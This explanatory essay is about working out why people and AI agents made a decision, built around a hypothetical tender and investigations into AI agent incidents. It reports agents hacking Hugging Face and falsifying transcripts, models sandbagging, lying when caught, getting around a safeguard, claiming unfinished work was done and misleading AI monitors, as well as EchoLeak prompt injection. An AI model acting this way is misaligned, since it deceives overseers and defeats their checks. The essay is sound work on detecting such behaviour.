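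The traces showed why so many agents cared about the scoring. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the exercises as intended, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them, an idea they got from a paper about ExploitGym. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Because their reason was based on a false belief, someone who knew only how the scoring really worked would have had trouble guessing it.

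But nobody could remove the belief and run the agents again to test how much it mattered. Mythos 5's traces had also contained a plausible reason, which Anthropic accepted until it ran further tests. The figure of 97 therefore counts agents whose traces mentioned an interest in the scoring, and some of them might have joined anyway. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

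In an interview, one OpenAI researcher said that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. The traces might not contain this explanation, because an agent may follow a habit from training without having any record of where it came from. The agreed scope did not include investigating the training.

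### Gaps in the records

During the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 280 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete the set was, the investigators picked agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each message came from. They found it for only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

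For the third visit, it provided almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and the probable author of nearly all the others. They estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Some transcripts ended early, and others had gaps because an agent's computing environment had reset.

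Wijk and colleagues used the fuller records to correct some of their earlier conclusions. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent. They also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case they saw was a small and obvious test, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases.

The transcripts did not include times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the date and time, for example in a reply from a website. When they tested the method on known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error that large could make the agent that copied an idea look like the one that suggested it.

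### AI analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators couldn't read them all. They delegated much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed subagents of their own and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues say they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the same time without this help, but they think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes.

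One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting humans returned ten results, but only three to six were genuine.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's software and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Because the other agents had approved the change, a second analyst thought the first might have made it sound too serious.

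Anthropic measured a similar effect when it gave the Mythos 5 transcript to an AI monitor designed to detect sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged about 50% of actions when the reasoning trace was removed but only about 1% when it was included, apparently because the model's claims about a simulation had persuaded the monitor. But the monitor detected the internal research model's attack only because that model had written about the harm it was doing.

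If the wholesaler's lawyer asks an AI system to summarise a long transcript, he should therefore ask for two summaries, one from a copy with the trace and one from a copy without it. Where the summaries disagree, he should read the original text himself.

The investigators had another reason to be careful with GPT-5.6 Sol, since about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. They didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

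Anthropic also relied on AI to read transcripts. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the group containing the Opus 4.6 incident. In a later, wider search, an initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. That search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity, although one Claude model was still judging the work of others.

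### Who set the terms?

Wijk and colleagues disclose limits on their independence. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions covered the agents' reasoning and collaboration, but not how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Two of these omitted topics bear directly on why the agents acted as they did.

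OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed no more than 30 word-for-word excerpts from the reasoning traces, although the investigators' private report contained over 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked places where they weren't sure what the agent had meant. Readers can't check these paraphrases, whereas Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript. OpenAI removed some information about how its research model had been trained and used, which might have helped explain the agents' habits.

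A critic could also question the investigators' incentives. They wrote that they were aware of the risk of discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report notes. They took no payment apart from the computing credit. OpenAI's staff answered their questions and supplied much more data when the investigators pointed out the gaps. Still, the investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

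Anthropic has offered METR broader terms for investigating its four incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says that METR can examine transcripts from outside the incident period and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks initially, and the two sides can extend it. METR has also called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

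On 5 November, METR published an analysis of how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. This analysis was redacted too, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. Outsiders can read Mythos 5's transcript, but until METR publishes its findings on the incidents, they have to rely on the company that trained the model for the results of the interviews and reruns.

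## How likely is each kind of witness to conceal its reasons?

A witness can know why a decision was made and still give a false reason. Suppose the wholesaler's manager chose the middle bid because a friend worked for that contractor. An interview that helps her remember the afternoon will only remind her what she has to hide. The lawyer therefore has to judge her sincerity separately from her self-knowledge. Patient questions help a sincere witness, but if she is lying, the lawyer has to give her a reason to stop or present a fact she can't explain away.

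### What people have to lose

The manager could lose her job or face a claim from the firm if she admits favouring a friend, so she has a motive to lie about the decision or say she can't remember it. If her boss told her over lunch which contractor he liked, she might describe her own reasoning truthfully but leave him out of her account from loyalty. She might also hide that she never finished reading the third bid, to protect her reputation for being thorough.

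Finding out early what a witness stands to lose helps a lawyer decide which parts of her account to check. An admission against her own interest deserves more weight than an excuse, though hindsight bias can make a sincere witness confess to doubts she never had. Nobody has a good figure for how often witnesses at inquiries lie, because undetected lies don't get counted.

H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, gave false evidence about the same March 1973 meeting that John Dean partly forgot. Haldeman told the Senate committee under oath that Nixon had said it would be wrong to raise a million dollars for the burglars. The tape of the meeting contradicted him, and he had listened to it before he testified. A jury convicted him of perjury on 1 January 1975. Without the tape, the senators would have had little evidence of which man's errors were honest.

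### Judging by manner

In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths as they listened, without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

Suppose one witness in five lies, and the lawyer is as good a judge as the average participant. If he thinks a particular witness is lying, the chance that he is right is

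(0.20 × 0.47) / (0.20 × 0.47 + 0.80 × 0.39) = 23%

where 0.39 is the share of truthful statements that people mistook for lies. His impression has moved the odds from 20% to 23%, which is hardly worth writing down. Experience wouldn't help him much either, since police officers and judges have done no better than students in such tests.

In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond found that people strongly associate seeming incompetent with lying, so an honest manager who loses her place in the file may seem less truthful than a fluent liar. They concluded that listeners miss lies mainly because liars' behaviour gives little away, rather than because listeners look for the wrong signs.

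### Making lies harder to tell

An oath has some effect even on people who face no punishment. Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues reported in 2019 that a signed promise to tell the truth halved the number of falsehoods in an experiment where lying paid, when the instructions called a false statement a lie. The effect was weaker with neutral wording. Under English law, perjury also carries a sentence of up to seven years in prison. But prosecutors have to prove the lie, and while they had a recording of what Haldeman heard, no recording could prove why the manager preferred a bid.

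Cross-examination works better if the questioner holds back evidence at first. In an experiment that Hartwig and colleagues published in 2006, 82 trainee police officers each interviewed a mock suspect who was either guilty or innocent of a staged theft. Officers who had learned to ask about the evidence before disclosing it judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the others. This gives the lawyer a second reason to keep the file from the manager at first, besides stopping her from taking her reasons from it. If the phone records show six calls to the winning contractor, he should ask whom she spoke to that week before he produces them. Pressing a witness without evidence is riskier. When Senator Baker did so, Dean began to supply exact words he couldn't have remembered.

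Interviewing people separately is an old way to catch a shared lie. Aldert Vrij and colleagues tested it in 2009 with pairs who had either eaten lunch together or invented the lunch. The liars had prepared for obvious questions and gave matching answers to them, but their answers matched less when the interviewer asked about the restaurant's layout or told them to draw it. The researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of liars and truth-tellers from their answers to these unexpected questions. The lawyer could ask the manager and her colleague Dan, separately, where they were sitting when they discussed the reference. This can expose an invented discussion, but if the discussion did take place, they may still be wrong about how much it mattered.

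### Reporting without punishment

Aviation authorities have instead tried removing the penalty for pilots who report their mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the crew that crashed. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for the American aviation regulator. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspension, and NASA removes names before it shares the report. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

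In the early 2000s Denmark's parliament gave air traffic controllers immunity for incidents they reported promptly. Reports to the Danish air traffic service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The same law made it an offence not to report, so the increase can't all be attributed to immunity. It is also little evidence of whether controllers gave their reasons truthfully, because it measures only how often they reported.

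Both schemes exclude accidents and deliberate wrongdoing, the cases that inquiries most often investigate, but an inquiry can ask for separate protection for its witnesses. In 2020, witnesses from firms involved in refurbishing Grenfell Tower, the London block where a fire had killed 72 people, threatened to refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. The attorney general then promised not to use their oral evidence to prosecute them, except for lying to the inquiry. The wholesaler's board could similarly promise the manager that she won't lose her job over an honest mistake. That might persuade her to admit that she skipped the third bid, but it wouldn't make her less loyal to her boss.

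### What models say after breaking the rules

An agent has no job or pension to protect, but training can reward concealment without anybody intending it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that developers train models to convince a grader that they have solved a problem, so training reinforces any trick that fools the grader. This pressure is strongest when the task is too hard. According to the same programme, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% and 10% for its two predecessors.

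An agent may also conceal something because somebody told it to. If the wholesaler had instructed the agent never to discuss how the firm scores its suppliers, a restored instance would still have that instruction in its context when the lawyer questioned it. He should read the instructions before treating an evasive answer as suspicious.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, carried out an early study of lying under questioning in December 2024. It put models in artificial situations where they could pursue a goal covertly, for example by disabling an oversight mechanism, and then asked what they had done. OpenAI's o1 kept up the deception in more than 85% of its follow-up answers. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) summarises the result by saying that the model mostly doubled down. Developers have replaced o1 several times since, so the figure doesn't describe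 current models.

More recent evidence comes from work in which nobody set out to provoke deception. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, collected for its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent exceeded its limits and behaved deceptively, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

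METR's *Progress Report* (2026) uses "deceptive" broadly, to cover lying to users, erasing evidence and choosing methods that are less likely to be noticed. In one case that 80,000 Hours describes, a model obtained the answer key and then made its own answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. The 25 deceptive cases are therefore not all lies told to a questioner. The figure of 25 out of 44 is also not a rate, because METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 21 cases came from reports that Anthropic had published about its own models, and companies that publish less will appear more honest. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also let companies withhold non-public information or leave the project without any announcement.

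No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its transcript or other logs. The agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of their transcripts, but the falsifications investigators saw were obvious. For now, an agent that misleads its user usually leaves a record that contradicts its account.

Anthropic has described dishonesty in its own models, though reports differ on which one. According to 80,000 Hours, the system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 4.7 listed "fabrication" and "dishonesty when caught" among the model's greatest weaknesses compared with human staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, says the example labelled "lied when caught" was about Claude Mythos Preview. A user asked that model to move some code, and a safeguard blocked its commands. Over about 70 exchanges, the model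 tried roughly 25 ways around the block.

### Lies and mistakes look alike

It is often unclear whether a model's false answer is a lie. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an exchange in which a user asked whether Anthropic's own software accepts two user messages in a row. The model said yes and gave a reason for some puzzling code, then reversed itself and cited documentation from memory. When the user told it to run a test, its first answer turned out to be right, but its reason was unfounded. An investigator who saw only the first two answers might have wrongly suspected the model of hiding something. Anthropic calls this a "confabulation cascade" and says that its models have a recurring problem with giving incorrect information in reply to direct questions. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 again lists fabrication and ignored corrections.

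*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI tested sometimes broke the rules of hacking exercises. When researchers asked afterwards about any cheating or suspicious actions, the models didn't reliably mention what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. The reasoning traces didn't settle the question, because many contained nothing about the cheating.

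Researchers can help separate lies from mistakes by checking whether a model gives the true answer when asked differently. Casademunt and Cywiński (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, did this with Chinese models that give false or misleading answers on censored topics. Their test is more natural than most because earlier experiments mainly used models that researchers had trained to lie. The Chinese models became more truthful when the formatting that marks a text as a conversation with an assistant was removed, or when they were first shown a few examples of honest answers. When asked to judge whether their own answers were false, they did almost as well as an uncensored model, so in many cases they evidently had the information they had withheld.

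The lawyer can use this test by giving the agent's explanation to another restored instance and asking whether it is accurate. If the instance disputes the explanation and cites a line in the transcript, he can check that line. He learns little if it agrees, because a model that sincerely confabulates will approve its own confabulation.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that resembles protected reporting. After the model has answered the user, a system message prompts it for a second output, the confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything uncertain. During training, a separate program scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep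 any reward it gained by cheating and receive more for admitting it.

In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but at least one label was wrong. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess was 4.4%. That seems to be a share of all tests rather than of violations, so how often the model hid a violation depends on how often it committed one. It would have hidden one violation in ten if it broke its instructions in 44% of tests, and one in five if it broke them in 22%.

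OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader that was easy to fool. The model learned to cheat on its answers, and its confessions became more accurate as it did. Most failures to confess occurred when the model had misunderstood its instructions or hadn't noticed a mistake. OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept.

The confession method depends on the truth being easier to write than a convincing lie, since the grader usually has no independent knowledge of what happened. This is plausible for broken instructions, because a grader can check some of them directly, for example by counting the words in a sentence. It is much less plausible for reasons, because "I rejected the cheapest bid because of the reference" is just as easy to write when it is false, and a grader could not tell from the answer. A confession from the purchasing agent might reveal that it never compared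 the warranty terms as instructed, but OpenAI itself uses the reasoning trace rather than the confession to see how a model reached its answer.

Li, Phuong and Tan tried a simpler kind of training, which they call self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each, one in which the model answers correctly and confirms its answer when asked, and one in which it answers wrongly and admits the mistake. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the 770 conversations, which contained nothing about secret goals.

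They then gave GPT-4.1 long tasks with a hidden objective and told it to keep that objective confidential. In one task it had to book flights for visitors to a conference but secretly use only American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more, much like a purchasing agent secretly told to favour one contractor. GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective before the training, but nearly always did afterwards, and it falsely confessed in no more than 1% of cases where none existed. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training.

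The trained model revealed more when the first question was multiple choice and the later ones gradually became more open. Starting with "What is your secret objective?" led to more denials. The reverse order works with people, so the lawyer should let the manager tell her story before he asks anything specific.

The training worked best when the model learned to report what it apparently believed. The researchers repeated the training with very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. When they trained it to call its wrong answers false, it mostly failed to confess in the later tasks, but much of the honesty returned when they trained it to call those answers true. This suggests that the method can make a model more sincere without making it better at knowing its reasons.

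The trained model may have confessed partly because it had become less likely to obey its main instructions, which included the order to keep quiet. When a user's request conflicted with those instructions, it followed them 61% of the time, down from 72%. The objectives were also written in the instructions, so an investigator with the transcript could have read them there. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to goals a model picked up in training, which it might be unable to describe.

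### Why copies can't corroborate one another

A perjury charge wouldn't deter a restored instance, but the lawyer can question as many copies as he likes, and no copy has heard what he asked the others. He can surprise each one with the same question, which he could do only once with the manager. He can also vary what he tells each copy about the consequences of its answer, as Anthropic did when it promised Mythos 5 that its operators wouldn't read a private note.

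Agreement between copies is worth far less than agreement between people, however. Suppose the lawyer thinks there is an even chance that the lukewarm reference decided the tender. Three colleagues took part in the decision and haven't discussed it since. Each would name the reference 80% of the time if it was the real reason, and 30% of the time if it wasn't, because it sounds plausible anyway. If all three name it, the odds that it was the real reason are

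(0.8 / 0.3)³ ≈ 19 to 1

or 95%. Now suppose the witnesses are three copies of the agent, and each is just as reliable as one colleague. The first copy to name the reference raises the odds to 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1, which is 73%. If the same weights and the same text mean that the other two would repeat whatever the first one said, they add nothing, and a thousand more copies would leave the figure at 73%. Sampling makes the answers vary a little, but it doesn't make the copies independent.

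Separate interviews catch human liars because liars struggle to agree in advance on every detail. Copies of an AI agent can give the same false account without planning it, because they start with the same material. Li, Phuong and Tan gave Claude Sonnet 4 a hidden objective and an innocent cover story. When they began its answer for it with words such as "My secret objective is", it mentioned the cover story in 97% to 100% of interrogations, so an investigator who relied on the answers agreeing would have believed the cover story.

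The lawyer learns more when the copies disagree. If half say that the agent worried about late completion and half say that it never considered the date, at least half are wrong, and he should look in the transcript for evidence for either account.

A model from another developer would be a more independent reader of the file, though not a fully independent one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. The tendency was stronger between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, and between more accurate models. If the lawyer wants a second opinion on the agent's account, he should choose a model from a different developer, but he shouldn't give its agreement too much weight.

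## How do courts and inquiries weigh such accounts, and what must be kept for them?

If the wholesaler ends up in court over the refrigeration, a judge may have to decide why it rejected the cheapest bid. English judges have long been wary of witnesses' memories. In *The Ocean Frost*, a 1985 fraud case, Lord Justice Goff advised testing a witness's account against facts proved by other means, particularly documents, and considering the witness's motives and the overall probabilities.

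### Why commercial judges prefer documents

Mr Justice Leggatt went further in *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), in which an investment company claimed that its bank had advised it badly years earlier. In *Evidence based on recollection*, the most quoted part of the judgment, he wrote that the legal system had not sufficiently absorbed a century of psychological research. The studies of flashbulb memories contradict the common assumptions that a vivid memory is probably accurate and that a confident witness is probably right.

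He also thought that litigation itself alters memories. Witnesses often have a stake in the result or a loyalty to one side. A lawyer usually drafts the witness's statement after the witness has reread the documents, and the draft may go through several versions. Months later, the witness rereads the statement before giving evidence. According to the extract in *Gestmin SGPS Sa v Credit Suisse (UK) Ltd and Another*, this process establishes the contents of the statement in the witness's mind, "whether they be true or false".

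Freshfields' *The weaknesses of evidence based on recollection* quotes Leggatt's advice that a judge in a commercial case should place "little if any reliance" on what witnesses recall of meetings and conversations. Judges should instead draw inferences from documents and from known or probable facts. He still found cross-examination useful because it tests the documents and gives the judge an idea of the witness's motives and working habits. John Dean's testimony about the White House was also more reliable on habits than on particular meetings.

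This advice is less useful for reasons than for conversations, since many documents don't record any reasons. But in *Simetra v Ikon* (2019), Lord Justice Males also valued documents from the time as evidence of motive and state of mind. He put most weight on internal e-mails and instant messages, because people write them less guardedly. By that standard, the "ref?? ask Dan" in the manager's notebook is better evidence than the approval note. 33 Bedford Row's *The Importance of Contemporary Documents* notes that a judge may also be able to draw inferences from a document's absence.

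### Judges who disagreed

In a 2019 medical negligence case, Judge Gore called the Gestmin approach "fraught with danger". According to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *CXB v North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust [2019] EWHC 2053 (QB)* (2019), his main objections were that Leggatt's remarks were not a legal principle, that Leggatt had made them without expert evidence or a review of the scientific literature, and that Gestmin was a commercial case. Judges have since taken more care over the science. For example, in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judging Truth from Memory* (2023), a lecture that discusses Gestmin, the speaker thanks two professors for checking a draft.

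The Court of Appeal considered the question later in 2019, in *Kogan v Martin*. Julia Kogan, an opera singer, said she was a joint author of the screenplay for *Florence Foster Jenkins*, which her former partner Nicholas Martin had written while they were together. The trial judge cited *Gestmin* and found against her. The appeal judges ordered a new trial, saying that *Gestmin* laid down no general principle and that a judge who disbelieves sworn evidence must explain why. A couple living together were unlikely to have documented all their conversations about a script, so the lack of documents proved little. At the second trial, the judge found Kogan was a joint author with a 20% share.

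The wholesaler's manager falls between the bank and the couple, because her firm keeps good records of bids and awards but she may have settled the choice with Dan in the corridor. If the judge ignored her memory of that conversation, the approval note would stand by default, although she may have written it only because the file required one.

A note written soon after a meeting can still be wrong. Hill Dickinson's *Encoding of memories, witness and documentary evidence* describes a case in which two honest witnesses disagreed about what was said at a meeting eight years earlier, and one of them had written a note within a day. The judge had to consider how memory might affect the note as well as the testimony, since a person who misunderstands a remark will write down the misunderstanding.

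England has also changed how lawyers prepare witness statements. Since April 2021, Practice Direction 57AC has applied to trial statements in the Business and Property Courts, which hear most large commercial disputes. A statement must list the documents the witness looked at while preparing it. On important disputed facts, the witness must say how well they remember and whether documents have refreshed their memory. Lawyers should avoid leading questions where they can and use as few drafts as practicable. These rules help a judge tell which parts of an account may have come from documents rather than memory.

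A restored instance could meet the same standard more exactly, because its context window contains everything it has read about the tender. The lawyer could attach that text, the model version, the wording of his question and every answer he received, including those that didn't suit him.

### Records that replace memory

In American federal courts, Rule 803(5) lets a lawyer have a witness's record read aloud if the witness once knew about the matter, can no longer recall it well enough to testify fully and accurately, and made or approved the record while the matter was fresh in their memory. There must also be evidence, usually from the witness, that the record accurately reflects what they knew. Jurors normally hear the record but don't get a copy, so that they don't give it more weight than live testimony.

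The neighbouring Rule 803(3), which is even closer to the lawyer's problem, admits a statement of someone's motive, intention or plan at the time they made it, but generally not a statement about what they remember or believed. An e-mail from the manager that said "I'm worried about this reference" could qualify, but one sent after the first breakdown, saying that she had been worried, generally would not.

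No witness can vouch for a reasoning trace as Rule 803(5) expects, although the trace looks like the first e-mail. The experiments with planted hints also give reason not to assume that the trace is complete.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has had to work without some of its most revealing records, including WhatsApp messages from senior politicians. When former prime minister Boris Johnson gave evidence in December 2023, about 5,000 messages were missing from his phone. They dated from 30 January to June 2020, which included the start of the first national lockdown. Johnson thought a fault in the app might have erased them. Former chancellor Rishi Sunak said he had changed phones several times and his messages hadn't transferred. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's former first minister, had deleted hers but said the official record contained everything relevant.

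The inquiry could get some messages from other people's phones. For the rest, it had to ask politicians what they remembered more than three years later. It also had notes that Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had written in the evenings to unload his thoughts. These notes are good evidence of what Vallance was thinking, but only an observer's account of why ministers acted.

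### Can a machine testify?

A model can't be prosecuted for perjury, and the US hearsay rule doesn't cover its statements. That rule restricts the use of statements made outside court to prove that they are true, but it applies only to statements by people. It could therefore keep out a colleague's unsworn account of the tender, while other rules would govern a model's account.

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), law professor Andrea Roth argued that some machine output requires a court to trust the machine as a source, much as it would trust a witness. The output may be misleading because of the machine's design, its inputs or a mistake in its analysis, and outsiders may be unable to tell which. Because lawyers cannot usefully cross-examine a machine such as a breath-testing device, Roth suggested other safeguards. The opposing side might be allowed to test the machine before trial or see its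 earlier outputs on the same subject, and courts might require corroboration for some kinds of output.

Britain's Horizon cases show the danger of trusting machine output. The Horizon accounting system could show shortfalls where no money was missing, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices in cases involving it. Roth's safeguards would have been useful to those defendants, who had little chance to examine the software. They would suit a restored agent even better, because the lawyer can change the reference and run the decision again.

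UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces a draft American rule on machine output that resembles expert opinion. If a party offers such output without an expert, the court may admit it only if it meets the requirements for expert testimony. Roughly, the output must help the court, rest on sufficient facts and come from reliable methods, reliably applied. The draft exempts basic scientific instruments.

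The draft has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee above it sent the draft back in June 2026 for revision and further study. LexVisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026) reports complaints that the draft was too broad, came too early or would cause lengthy side disputes. The committee scheduled a small conference with technical experts and practitioners for 15 October 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

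Even if it passed, Rule 707 might not cover the answer the lawyer most wants to use. It would apply to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. When a manager says she rejected a bid because of the reference, she is testifying about her own reasons, not giving an expert opinion. The same sentence from a restored instance might therefore fall outside the rule, although the court has more reason to doubt it than to doubt the manager's. An analysis of a hundred reruns looks much more like expert evidence.

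The existing Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to authenticate evidence by describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, critics say the rule confuses whether evidence is authentic with whether it is true. The firm's records might prove that a transcript came from the purchasing agent, but they can't prove that the agent's explanation is true.

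An English civil court would probably spend less time deciding whether to admit the transcript than deciding how much weight to give it. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 generally allows second-hand statements as evidence. It directs judges to consider, among other things, whether the statement was made at the time of the events and whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent. Parliament wrote these tests for people, but they are also sensible to apply to an agent.

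### Executives who answer for an agent

On 6 October 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, about agents that had accessed government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that a model obtained non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by e-mailing a publicly available address.

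Kwon could speak with some authority about the delay, because it was the company's decision. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes his explanation that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. When the committee asked why nobody had contacted ministers directly, he said staff had seen it as a technical matter and wanted to speak to their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The two reasons are compatible because they answer slightly different questions. The committee could test both by checking e-mails and questioning the staff involved.

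The agent's own reasons are harder to establish. OpenAI said the breach happened during an evaluation, while the model was searching for answers, and Kwon called it accidental. He was reporting what the company had learned about an agent, so his account can't be more reliable than the records behind it. Kwon also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't e-mailed the agency. An executive can apologise and promise changes, but to establish the agent's reasons, an inquiry needs the transcript and people who have studied it.

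OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents. Reporting would help investigators start before records disappear, but only if the companies had kept them.

### What the law requires people to keep

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to log events automatically. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties haven't started yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

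These duties would do little to help the wholesaler even if it were in the EU. Buying refrigeration isn't one of the listed uses, and a firm that deleted its logs after six months would have none left when the lawyer arrived at eight months. The Act also doesn't expressly require anyone to keep a reasoning trace. A log could show an auditor what the system did without explaining why.

Another provision applies after a serious incident with a high-risk system. Providers investigating the incident must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until they have informed the authorities. This rule is worth copying more widely, because a well-meant repair can destroy evidence.

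Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and work out which records would reveal them. They divide causes into system factors, such as training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task and its materials; and cognitive errors, such as misreading a document. If the purchasing agent chose badly, its training might have made it favour established suppliers, and the lawyer would need change logs and access to the model to investigate this. A subagent might instead have exaggerated the doubts about the reference in its summary, in which case the lawyer would need the subagent's transcript. Or the purchasing agent might have read three weeks as three months, and the lawyer would need its reasoning to check.

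Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an e-mail with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential data. Public advisories describe the weakness, but outsiders can't tell from them whether Copilot failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or recognised them and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the e-mail, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning trace. These records would narrow the possible explanations, but they might not settle which is right, because the trace might not show whether Copilot recognised the instructions as malicious.

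They also recommend keeping logs for longer where agents make purchases or financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem. This suits the tender, because a refrigeration plant can take months to fail. The public incident report could include a redacted log, while the company kept the full version for investigators.

### Reasons in a form

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes that agents record their reasons in fixed fields as they work. At each step, the agent states why it chose an action, what it concluded from the result and how that changed its plan. It also records each version of the plan and finishes with a verdict, the supporting evidence and a level of confidence. In the paper's main example, an agent investigating a database failure finds that one computer isn't accepting connections, abandons its original plan and traces the problem to a lack of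 memory.

The argument for recording an agent's reasons when it acts is that different reasons can produce identical actions. One agent might check a connection because it is testing every part of the system in order, and another because of a clue in the error message, but their action logs would be the same. Someone could search the agent's ordinary text for its reasons later, but the wording would vary from run to run, and the agent might not have stated its reasons at all.

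Fixed fields would help the wholesaler compare hundreds of tenders, such as to find out how often the agent cites references when it rejects the lowest bid. They are less useful for explaining a single tender if the raw trace survives. An agent required to fill in a "reason" field will enter something, but according to the paper, the entry may be a rationalisation or plausible but empty. Having to write a reason might also change the decision, as thinking aloud changed some of the decisions in Russo's experiments.

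The paper therefore adds separate programs that record tool calls, commands and file changes in a place the agent can't edit. Another program compares these records with the agent's account. It could catch an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when it searched Ashburn. For the tender, it could show that the agent never opened the third bid's warranty terms, but not that the reference was the real reason.

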